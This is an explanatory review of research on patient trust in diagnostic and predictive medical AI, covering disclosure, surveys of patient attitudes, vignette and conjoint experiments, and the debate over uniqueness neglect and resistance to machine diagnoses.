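# Patient Trust in Diagnostic and Predictive AI When Patients Are Not Told How It Is Used

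## What does it mean for a patient to trust medical AI, and what is the patient usually not told?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large numbers of past cases and applies them to a new patient. Hospitals and clinics use it to read scans, suggest diagnoses and estimate who is likely to fall ill. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI devices for clinical use by September 2024. Patients seldom operate these devices themselves. They usually receive the result from a clinician and must decide whether to rely on it, sometimes without knowing that software was involved.

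Patients screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, could be unaware that software grades their images. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, a trial protocol from US community clinics, describes how the screening works. A trained operator opens a screening order in the patient's electronic record, photographs the retina and sends the images to a server for grading. If the software detects more than mild disease, the clinic immediately refers the patient to a retina specialist. People in the trial have given consent and know about the software, but a patient in an ordinary clinic could go through the same steps and assume that a doctor had looked at the images. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no doctor reviews the images at the point of care with IDx-DR, the first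 system of this kind, which the FDA authorised in April 2018.

Such a patient may not know that the clinic used AI, how the software gets from a photograph to a result, how often the result is wrong, or what the clinician did with it. *Opacity of use* means not knowing whether, when or how a clinician used a system, and *system opacity* means not knowing how the system works or how well it performs.

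A clinic can end opacity of use with a few sentences, because its staff know how they used the AI. System opacity is harder to remove, because the clinician may not understand the system either, and even published performance figures take some work to interpret. In the trial of 900 patients that led to its authorisation, IDx-DR correctly flagged 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). If a clinic screened 1,000 people, of whom 100 had the disease, the software would refer about 87 of the 100 and miss about 13 at those rates. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease, so nearly half of the patients with a positive result would not have it.

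Clinicians also use such software in different ways. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, distinguish a system that only highlights features of a retinal image from one that proposes a diagnosis. They also distinguish a doctor who looks at the output alongside the image from one who first forms a view alone. A patient who hears only "we used AI" could be in any of these situations. According to Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, patients rarely learn about a system's performance, training data or oversight, and even how the clinician uses it may be unclear to them.

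### The tools, and who sees the output

The retinal screening system is *diagnostic AI*, software that suggests or makes a judgement about a condition the patient has now. *Predictive AI* estimates the chance that a patient will develop a condition or get worse. Both may use the same photograph. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes DeepDR Plus, which uses a single retinal image to predict the risk that retinopathy will progress within five years. A specialist can check a diagnosis within days by examining the eye, but nobody can check a five-year forecast that soon. A patient who is told the risk is 20% and stays well learns almost nothing about whether that figure was right.

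An autonomous screening system sends its result to the clinic's staff, who act on it. Much other diagnostic and predictive AI works as *clinical decision support*, a term for any tool, AI or not, that gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about a patient. The patient sees the clinician's decision but not the tool's output.

Doctors used *risk calculators* long before they used AI. A risk calculator is a simple published formula that estimates a patient's risk from a few facts, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The clinician usually sees the result first, but can go through the calculation with the patient, who can repeat it by hand. Anyone can see how the formula works, although how well it predicts is still a question for research.

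Patients use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini themselves, typing the question and reading the answer, and the clinician may never see either. They know they are using AI but still cannot see how it produces its answers. Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 papers for *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* and observe that much public discussion of AI centres on chatbots. People who tell a pollster they distrust AI in medicine may therefore be thinking of chatbots rather than software that reads scans.

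### Trust, reliance and acceptance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A patient's trust is then a willingness to depend on a clinician, system or institution that the patient cannot fully check.

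Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, hold that trusting also requires recognising a risk and accepting it. A patient who does not know that software graded the photograph has not recognised or accepted the risk of the software making an error. The patient is exposed to that risk but neither trusts nor distrusts the software, and any trust the patient has is in the clinic.

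Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust software. Annette Baier argued that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a broken alarm clock, which disappoints its owner without betraying anyone. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* sets out Hatherley's argument that medical AI can be reliable but never trustworthy, because it has no commitments to break. Ferrario and colleagues reply with a less demanding definition, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. This fits a doctor, who could check the output and decides not to, better than it fits patients, most of whom do no monitoring in the first place. Empirical researchers often ignore this dispute, and the review *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency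 healthcare* found few papers that defined trust. A survey answer about "trust in AI" may therefore reflect a view of the software, of the people who chose it, or of both.

*Trustworthiness* is how far a clinician, system or institution deserves trust, and patients can misjudge it. Sagona and colleagues describe a commonly used risk-prediction tool that gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. Its designers had used past health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. An ordinary consultation would not have revealed this fault to a patient.

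*Reliance* is the behaviour of following a result or acting on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not fully determine it. *Acceptance* requires less than trust. Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, point out that patients who do not trust AI may still accept it because they have no other way to get a diagnosis. Emergency patients are an extreme case because they have no time to build trust and no choice about the equipment.

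*Calibrated trust* is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See give one example of too much trust and one of too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also want trust to have resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when a system's capability does. A hospital leaflet that made patients equally comfortable with every tool would raise trust but leave resolution at zero. Similarly, in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts agreed that only warranted trust in medical AI should be promoted. Increasing patients' trust in AI and calibrating it are separate aims, and a measure that serves one can defeat the other.

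### Whom the patient trusts, and on what grounds

A patient can trust the tool, the clinician who uses it or the institution that bought it. Someone may trust their family doctor but not the hospital's purchasing decisions. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a chain of trust in which the physician judges whether to trust the system's output, and the patient judges whether to trust the physician's reliance on it.

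Berger and colleagues found much the same when they interviewed 18 Norwegian men whose doctors had used an AI tool to help diagnose their prostate cancer. The men relied on health professionals to explain the tool and vouch for it. All of them had agreed to the use of AI, and they described good earlier experiences with hospitals, so the interviews show how trust in clinicians can extend to a tool in favourable conditions. Patients with reason to distrust hospitals have less trust in clinicians to extend to the tool.

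Mayer and colleagues reduce the many proposed grounds for trust to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so skill in grading retinal images is no reason to trust a system to read chest X-rays. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Software can plausibly offer ability, but benevolence and integrity have to come from the people who develop and use it, and patients may have reason to doubt them. Sagona and colleagues give the example of a hospital that might tune a decision-support tool for efficiency, so that it favours cheaper treatments and leaves some patients undertreated.

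Ability is also the hardest thing for a patient to judge. Few people could tell a good reading of a retinal photograph from a bad one, whether a doctor or an AI did it. Bracic and colleagues note that trust in clinicians is associated with empathy, communication and knowledge of the patient, not directly with competence. Patients judge by what they can see, which with AI is likely to be the clinician's manner, the hospital's name or a regulator's approval.

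Judging by such signs can be reasonable. Patients accept MRI scans without understanding the machine, and Sagona and colleagues observe that people trust paracetamol, although its precise mechanism remains unclear, because it is backed by trials, regulators and decades of use. They add that the comparison is weaker for AI, because a system's output depends on its training data and its developers' assumptions, and a clinician may struggle to tell when it is biased, by how much and in which direction. If a patient trusts the tool because the doctor does, that trust is only as well founded as the doctor's.

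### How researchers measure trust, and how to read their numbers

Surveys put the same questions to many people, so they can show how common an attitude is. Interviews and focus groups usually involve too few people to show that, but they bring out the reasons behind an attitude in people's own words. In the focus groups of *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, one participant asked, "How did it make that decision?"

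Researchers study what causes trust to rise or fall with *vignette experiments*, in which people read randomly assigned versions of a described situation. Schaffernak and colleagues asked people in Germany to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations and varied only what the doctor's software did. Because the versions were assigned at random, a difference in average ratings between the groups is evidence that the wording caused it. The two samples, of 489 and 570 people, had an average age of about 25, which is young for an eye clinic. The researchers excluded 95 of the 625 people who responded to the first experiment because they could not say correctly afterwards whether and how the doctor had used AI, which shows that people do not always take in what they are told.

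Bracic and colleagues ran a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several features at once. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine a rash that an AI model diagnoses from a photograph. Each person chose six times between two visits that differed at random in six features, including the AI's accuracy and FDA approval. Averaged over the other features, a clinician's presence raised the chance that people chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. The method measures how much each fact affects people's choices when they are told it. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes patients know these facts, which patients in real clinics mostly do not.

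Studies in this area often report an *odds ratio*, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. If 50 of 100 people accept a diagnosis without an explanation, the odds are 1. If 60 of 100 accept it with one, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5, although only a fifth more people accepted the diagnosis. If 90 of 100 accepted it without an explanation, the same odds ratio would mean that about 93 accepted it with one.

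A *standardised effect size* lets researchers compare results from different rating scales. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings are normally distributed and *d* is 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Schaffernak and colleagues planned their first experiment around pilot effects of roughly 0.10 to 0.52, so the two groups' answers would overlap heavily even at the top of that range.

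Most of these studies record what people say they would do. Lee and See place trust in a sequence from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour, and circumstances can prevent an intention from becoming behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. A patient who tells a researcher they would refuse AI may go along with it when the only available appointment includes it.

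Patients' behaviour is stronger evidence of what they will do, though it can mislead about their reasons. In the ACCESS randomised trial, described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, all the young people with diabetes who were offered an autonomous AI eye examination during a diabetes visit completed it, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral and education. The AI group did not have to make a second appointment, so convenience could account for much of the gap, whatever they thought of the software.

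## What do patients know about AI in their care, how far do they trust it, and do they want to be told?

Many patients do not know whether a clinician has used AI in their care. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults whether, as far as they knew, any doctor or other provider had ever done so. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 16% answered yes, 37% answered no and 46% were not sure. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 25% answered yes, compared with 11% of those with a high school diploma or less, but the two groups were about equally likely to be unsure. Of all those who answered yes, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used AI.

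Some of the people who answered no are probably mistaken. More than 80% of the 1,692 doctors in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI in their work, and HIPAA Journal cites official figures that 71% of US hospitals used AI tools in 2024. These figures do not measure how many patients AI has affected. The doctors mostly used it to write notes and summarise documents or research, and a doctor who uses AI for some patients may not use it for others.

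In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026) asked 313 patients of San Francisco's safety-net health system about particular uses of AI. The system serves many people with few other options for care, and the survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025. While 84% knew of commercial uses of AI, only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease and 40% of AI for predicting illness or death. These figures may be too high, because only 5% of the people invited took part, the survey was electronic, and 71% of participants scored high on technology literacy. The researchers weighted the answers to resemble the hospital's patients, but weighting cannot correct for any tendency of people interested in AI to reply more often.

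Pew's survey also has a low overall response rate, at 3% when everyone who declined to join its panel or later left it is counted (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*). However, 86% of the panel members sampled for this survey answered it, and they had joined the panel before being asked about medical AI, so interest in the subject is less likely to have affected who took part.

Patients can be just as unsure whether AI played a part in a single, serious diagnosis. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. Four said AI had played a part in their diagnosis, 35 said it had not and 12 did not know.

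### How many patients trust it

Estimates of trust range from 15% to 64%, largely because researchers ask about different things. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on questionnaires collected from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports on a nationally representative survey of 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* describes a University of Southern California study that asked 10,035 US adults about trust in 2024. Phelps and colleagues also asked their San Francisco patients about trust.

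| Source | What people had to judge | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|
| The ASCO Post | Whether they trust AI to give a diagnosis as much as a human expert, or more | 15.1% |
| Nong and Platt | Whether they trust their health care system to use AI responsibly | 34.2% (fairly or very true) |
| Busch and colleagues | "How much do you trust an AI to provide accurate information about your diagnosis?" | 43.6% (much or very much) |
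| Phelps and colleagues | Whether they would trust AI recommendations given to their doctor | About 64% |

The lowest figure comes from a comparison with human experts, and a person can trust AI a good deal while trusting a doctor more. The highest comes from a question in which a doctor acts as an intermediary between the AI and the patient. When Busch and colleagues asked patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors, 72.9% wanted the doctor and the AI to make the diagnosis together, with the doctor deciding. Only 6.6% wanted doctors to work without AI, and 4.4% wanted AI to work alone.

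Survey results also depend on the answer options. Most patients outside the 43.6% who trusted AI on their diagnosis did not report distrust, since 37.7% chose "medium" and only 18.6% chose "little" or "very little". In the same survey, 57.6% of patients viewed AI in medicine positively, yet 71.4% said they would rather visit a facility that uses it. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients take AI as a sign of a modern hospital. A simpler explanation may be that a third of patients answered "neutral" to the general question, while the question about facilities had no neutral option.

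The 43.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of patients worldwide who trust AI. Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, with about half distributed in radiology departments. The people who filled them in may differ from those who did not. Answers also varied a good deal between hospitals. In Asia and North America, 49% of respondents trusted AI on their diagnosis, compared with 39% in Europe.

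More recent polls show the same sensitivity to wording. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four Americans is comfortable with a doctor using AI. A month later, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported that most Americans are comfortable with AI weighing in on their care as long as humans oversee it. Similarly, more than half of Pew's June respondents would accept AI that analyses scans and laboratory tests under a professional's supervision, but people objected to AI driving the diagnosis (CBS News, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*).

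Openness to medical AI may be falling. Lindell's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* describes a poll of 1,007 US adults for Ohio State University's medical centre. It found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care in 2026, down from 52% in 2024. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief informatics officer, attributes the fall to the usual hype cycle of a new technology. His explanation is conjecture, since two measurements two years apart can show a decline but not its cause.

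### Who trusts it more, and who less

Patients are less willing to accept AI for more serious illnesses. Busch and colleagues asked how serious an illness could be before AI should play no part. The answers imply that 89% would accept AI for a minor illness such as a cold, 61% for something like appendicitis and 34% for a severe condition such as cancer. Yet 54.6% of the patients who answered another question in the same survey approved of "certified AI software" that diagnoses cancer. The severity question did not mention certification or describe what the AI would do, so some patients may have pictured an untested system acting alone.

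Patients' health made a larger difference. Of the 199 patients who rated their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Two-thirds of the patients in very poor health attended hospitals in the Global South, so the gap partly reflects where people live, but it remained large after Busch and colleagues adjusted for differences between hospitals. They suggest that depression or bad experiences during long treatment might make seriously ill people more sceptical, but they measured neither.

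Studies disagree about whether people who know more about AI trust it more. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 83% of self-described AI experts viewed medical AI positively, compared with 38% of patients who had never heard of AI. The experts' odds of giving a more trusting answer were three to five times as high, depending on the question. Phelps and colleagues found that patients more aware of AI saw more benefit in it. In the University of Southern California study, people who had heard of or used AI chatbots were more likely to trust an AI diagnosis.

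Nong and Platt did not find this link between knowledge and trust. They tested knowledge with a single true-or-false statement, that AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. People who answered correctly had 1.25 times the odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.7), which is compatible with no difference or a moderate one. A single question is a crude test of knowledge. Self-ratings are also flawed, because people who like technology tend to read about it and call themselves well informed, so their enthusiasm could explain both their knowledge and their trust.

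Phelps and colleagues propose educating patients about AI, partly because respondents who were more aware of it tended to see more benefit in it. Their survey cannot show that such education would change anyone's mind. A rise in trust also would not show that trust had become better calibrated, because the trust questions did not describe how well any particular system performs.

In Nong and Platt's data, general trust in the health system predicted trust in its use of AI much more strongly than knowledge did. People with high general trust had 4.29 times the odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly. If 20 of every 100 people with low general trust did so, about 52 of every 100 with high general trust would. Some of this link is unsurprising, since a person who trusts a hospital with most things will probably trust it with software too. But the link is also consistent with patients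 judging only the institution because they cannot inspect the tool.

People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had about a third lower odds of trusting the health system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66). They were also less likely to believe it would protect them from a harmful AI tool (odds ratio 0.57). Both associations held after Nong and Platt adjusted for general trust, race, income and education. Because they surveyed people only once, they cannot prove that discrimination caused the distrust. If it did, better information about the software would not address that cause.

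Age and sex mattered less, though women were somewhat less trusting than men in both surveys. In the hospital survey, 45% of women and 51% of men had much or very much confidence that AI could improve health care. Neither age nor education was clearly linked to patients' general view of medical AI in that survey.

### Whether patients want to be told

Most people surveyed want to be told when AI is used in their care. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it is that a provider "tells you if they are using artificial intelligence (AI) in your healthcare", and 72% said extremely or very important, 16% somewhat important, and 7% not too important or not important at all. In San Francisco, 92% wanted to be notified when clinicians use AI tools in their care.

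Pew also asked half of its sample about specific tasks. About 80% wanted to know if AI analyses a scan, makes a diagnosis or explains laboratory results, and 72% wanted to know if it takes notes during the appointment. Even for scheduling an appointment, 56% said the provider should tell them if AI is used.

Majorities in every group that Pew Research Center compared thought it highly important to be told about AI in their care. The share was 74% among women and 68% among men, and it rose from 68% of adults under 30 to 76% of those aged 65 and over. It was 75% among white adults, 67% among Black adults and 66% among Hispanic adults. The lower shares among Black and Hispanic adults suggest that the wish to be told doesn't come mainly from distrust of hospitals, since one might then expect it to be strongest in groups that have often faced discrimination there. However, comparing whole groups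 is a rough test of why individuals want to be told.

Being told about AI is different from having a choice about it. Yam and colleagues report that 53% of Americans felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more. A waiting-room notice could satisfy patients who only want to know about the AI, but it would not give them a way to refuse it.

In interviews, some patients said they did not need to be told. Koshmanova and colleagues spoke to 16 of the men in Liège about a planned tool that would help doctors decide who needs a biopsy. "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," one said of his doctor, adding that he did not ask a plumber about tools either. Another wanted to be told so that he would know AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A third thought patients should be able to consider AI's role when deciding on an intervention. The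 11 doctors in the study were also divided. Some saw disclosure as respect for the patient's autonomy, while others feared it would confuse patients or alarm them with false positives.

Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, heard a similar range of views in 2023 at two English hospitals that had tried out software for reading stress echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart under strain). Some of the nine patients wanted assurance that the software was safe and certified. Others pointed out that nobody explains how other diagnostic tools work. One said, "I'm not really worried about how that outcome was achieved," and wanted only to hear whether the result was good or bad. Some participants thought that telling patients would become unnecessary once AI was an ordinary part of care.

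The polls and the interviews are compatible. The interviews involved only 25 patients, and about a fifth of Pew's respondents also thought being told was at most somewhat important. The interviewed patients were in unusually favourable circumstances too. Nine in ten of the men surveyed in Liège rated their past health care as good or very good, and eight of the nine English patients already knew about the software because they had joined a trial of it.

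The methods also differ, because people can answer yes in a poll without considering the time a doctor would spend explaining or the worry the news might cause, while in an interview they can say that it depends on the doctor or on what the AI did. The polls are therefore good evidence that most people think a provider should tell them, but weaker evidence of how much detail they would want during a real appointment. Polls also cannot show whether hearing about AI would raise or lower patients' trust, which takes an experiment.

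### Why people wary of AI in the clinic consult it at home

Many of the people who give these cautious answers also ask chatbots about health. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 51% of adults used AI chatbots, and 1,306 of the 3,488 respondents used them for at least one of eight health purposes. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) cites a lower figure from an earlier, narrower Pew question, which found that 22% had used chatbots to gather health information. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

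The contrast is sharpest in the Ohio State poll, where only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, yet 51% had used it to help make an important health decision without consulting a professional. At least 9% must have used AI this way without being open to it in their care, because the 51% who had used it and the 58% who were not open to it add up to 109%. The overlap could be far larger. But the University of Southern California study found that people who use chatbots trust AI diagnoses more than others do, so some of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing people who are wary of AI with people who are keen on it.

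In a Pew survey, 55% of chatbot users said they used one to get health information quickly, 43% to get it at little or no cost, and 35% to ask about something they were uncomfortable discussing. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that cost and access to care lead many people, especially younger ones, to use chatbots. None of these reasons requires much trust, since someone with a worrying symptom at midnight may doubt a chatbot and still prefer its answer to none.

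People who use chatbots for health have moderate opinions of them. Of these users, 46% found the information very or extremely helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. Only 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Many also use a chatbot alongside a doctor rather than in place of one. Of all chatbot users, 42% had used one to learn more about a diagnosis a professional had given them.

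Why someone who uses a chatbot at home would object to AI in the clinic is unknown, because these polls included no question comparing the two settings. The reason may be control. At home people choose to open the chatbot, see its reply and can ignore it, whereas in the clinic someone else decides whether to use AI and the patient may never see the output. The finding that 63% want more say over AI in their care is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

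Another possibility is that people fear AI in the clinic will weaken their relationship with their doctor. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 47% expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expected it to improve. Patients may suspect that software in the consulting room will reduce their time with the doctor, which a chatbot used at home does not do. A researcher could separate the two explanations by offering people the same tool in the clinic and varying whether they can decline it and whether the doctor spends less time with them.

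## Why do patients resist a diagnosis that comes from a machine?

Patients might resist a machine's diagnosis because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them, or because they think it makes more mistakes than a doctor. They may also fear losing contact with a person, doubt that anyone would be held responsible for an error, worry about where their data will go, or suspect that the software works less well for people like them. Polls and interviews show which reasons people give, and experiments can test which ones affect their choices.

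In the much-cited paper *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) attributed patients' resistance to *uniqueness neglect*, the belief that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case. Participants saw care from AI as standardised, according to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*. A patient with this belief can accept that a system is right for 90 patients in 100 and still expect it to be wrong in their own case.

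### The experiments behind uniqueness neglect

Longoni and colleagues measured the resistance before looking for its cause. In study 1, people were less likely to use a health service when AI provided it than when a comparable human did. In study 2, participants would pay more to switch from an AI provider to a human than to switch the other way. Studies 3A to 3C covered skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants saw two providers' past performance and favoured the better one less strongly when it was a machine than when it was a human.

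Study 4 was a conjoint experiment in which people chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers calculated a utility for each feature, which is positive if the feature attracts people and negative if it puts them off. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), their later reply to critics, repeats the results, with average utilities of −29.78 for an automated provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. Individual scores for the automated provider varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, about 28% of participants favoured the machine.

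Studies 5 and 6 linked the resistance to uniqueness neglect. In study 5, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. Study 6 used mediation analysis, which tests whether a suspected cause statistically accounts for an effect, and found that uniqueness neglect helped account for people's reluctance to use AI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people who disliked the machine for some other reason may also have agreed that it would overlook what made them unique.

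In the last three studies, participants' resistance to AI disappeared when the researchers described its care as personalised (study 7), when the care was for someone else (study 8), or when the AI only supported a human's decision (study 9).

Study 8 is the best evidence for uniqueness neglect. If people objected because they thought machines were inaccurate, or that nobody answers for their mistakes, they should object on another patient's behalf too, whereas seeing themselves as unusual and others as typical would make them object only for themselves. But participants may also have worried less about risks to a stranger, which would produce the same result. The doubt about Study 7 is that "personalised" may simply make a system sound more advanced. Study 9 does little to separate the possible reasons for resistance, because a doctor who makes the decision can also catch errors, talk to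 the patient and take responsibility.

### When people know that the machine performs better

In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better* (2020), Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead argued that Longoni and colleagues had overlooked an important finding in their own data. Pezzo and Beckstead re-examined studies 3A to 3C, in which participants rated their preference between provider X and provider Y on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured Y. Provider X was always human. Provider Y was either another human or a computer, with a record equal to X's, slightly better or much better.

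People preferred the human to the computer when their records were equal, but preferred the computer when its record was better. The more accurate computer's average rating was above 4 in all six comparisons, and Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that chance was unlikely to explain this. In skin-cancer screening, the average was 4.64 for a slightly better computer and 5.97 for a much better one. By their measure, relative accuracy affected preferences two to three times as much as whether the option was a human or a computer.

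In their reply, Longoni and colleagues denied claiming that people always reject AI. They described the choice of provider as a *compensatory* decision, in which a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. On this view, a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can outweigh a patient's resistance to AI.

The two sides disagree more about which comparison matters than about the data. Pezzo and Beckstead found that people choose a better machine over a worse doctor, while Longoni and colleagues found that people favour a better machine less strongly than an equally good human. Pezzo and Beckstead's comparison matters most to a hospital that already has a more accurate system.

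Longoni and colleagues' conclusion that people are less sensitive to performance when the provider is a machine looks doubtful. If it were right, gains in accuracy should have raised the preference for a machine less than the preference for a human, but Pezzo and Beckstead point out that the original analysis found no such interaction. The machine's ratings started lower but rose with accuracy about as much as the human's did, so participants seem to have applied a roughly fixed penalty. Good performance figures can offset such a penalty, but most patients never see any, let alone a machine's record next to their doctor's.

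### The same advice under three labels

People could also be reacting to the advice itself, since machines and doctors may write differently. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ruled this out in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* by showing 2,280 people in two experiments the same four exchanges between a patient and an online medical service, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They varied only the stated source, telling one group that the answers came from a doctor, another that they came from an AI chatbot, and a third that they came from both together. Every answer was in fact a ChatGPT draft that a doctor had edited.

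The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Those who saw the doctor label rated the advice as more reliable (*d* = 0.28) and more empathetic (*d* = 0.27) than those who saw the AI label. These differences were small. A random person from the doctor group would rate the advice as more reliable than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time. Advice with the label naming both was rated no better than advice with the AI label. The second experiment, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved (*d* of at least 0.31).

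Everyone read the same words, so the advice's quality, tone, accuracy and attention to the patient's circumstances cannot explain the differences. The label must have changed what readers assumed. They may have assumed that a machine does not care, makes more mistakes or overlooks individual details (uniqueness neglect), but we cannot tell from the experiment which. Reis and colleagues suggest that AI may seem dehumanising or prone to uniqueness neglect, but they did not test either explanation. A general dislike of AI is less likely, because the label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

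The labels also had no clear effect on curiosity. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. In the doctor group, 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the combined group, differences small enough to be due to chance. Saving a link requires no commitment, so people may be willing to try a tool whose advice they would hesitate to follow.

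When people do not know the source, they may even prefer the machine's answers. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people evaluated medical advice without being told who wrote it. They rated the AI's answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. The style of AI-written advice therefore does not put readers off, but it is a poor guide to whether the advice is correct.

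The low ratings for doctor and AI together seem to contradict study 9, in which a supporting role for AI removed the resistance. This may be because the human made the decision in study 9, whereas Reis and colleagues described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised and supplemented. Consistent with this explanation, *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (2026), a national survey experiment on family doctors in China, found that people's intention to seek care was fairly stable while AI played a small part but dropped sharply once AI became the main decision-maker. The question remains open, because vignette experiments on doctors who use AI have given inconsistent results, as Schaffernak and colleagues note.

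### Fear of error, loss of contact and bias

People resist AI for reasons beyond a belief that machines make more mistakes overall. Pezzo and Beckstead note that participants in studies 2 and 5 to 8 had read that the human and the AI were equally accurate, so unless they disbelieved this, they preferred the human for some other reason. They may have feared particular kinds of error. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI than a human when the result was good news, such as being told that their symptoms needed no medical care. They trusted the AI's good news less, and the effect was stronger in people who were anxious about their health. This caution is understandable because a false all-clear can leave an illness untreated, whereas a false alarm usually leads to another test.

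Evidence on the loss of human contact is mixed. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, gave 249 people a medical consultation with a doctor, an AI, or an AI working with a doctor. Participants trusted the doctor's diagnosis more, rating it about 4.8 on average, against about 4.3 to 4.6 for the other two. But their ratings of the relationship and of their own emotions did not differ significantly. Reis and colleagues did find lower ratings for empathy. Experiments like these are a weak test because no participant loses time with their own doctor.

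Some patients might prefer less human contact. Longoni and colleagues predicted that many people would choose a machine for stigmatized conditions, such as sexually transmitted diseases. Guo and Chen tested a similar idea by comparing AIDS with heart disease, and found that the illness did not significantly affect how much people preferred a doctor. With only 249 participants, they could have missed a small effect.

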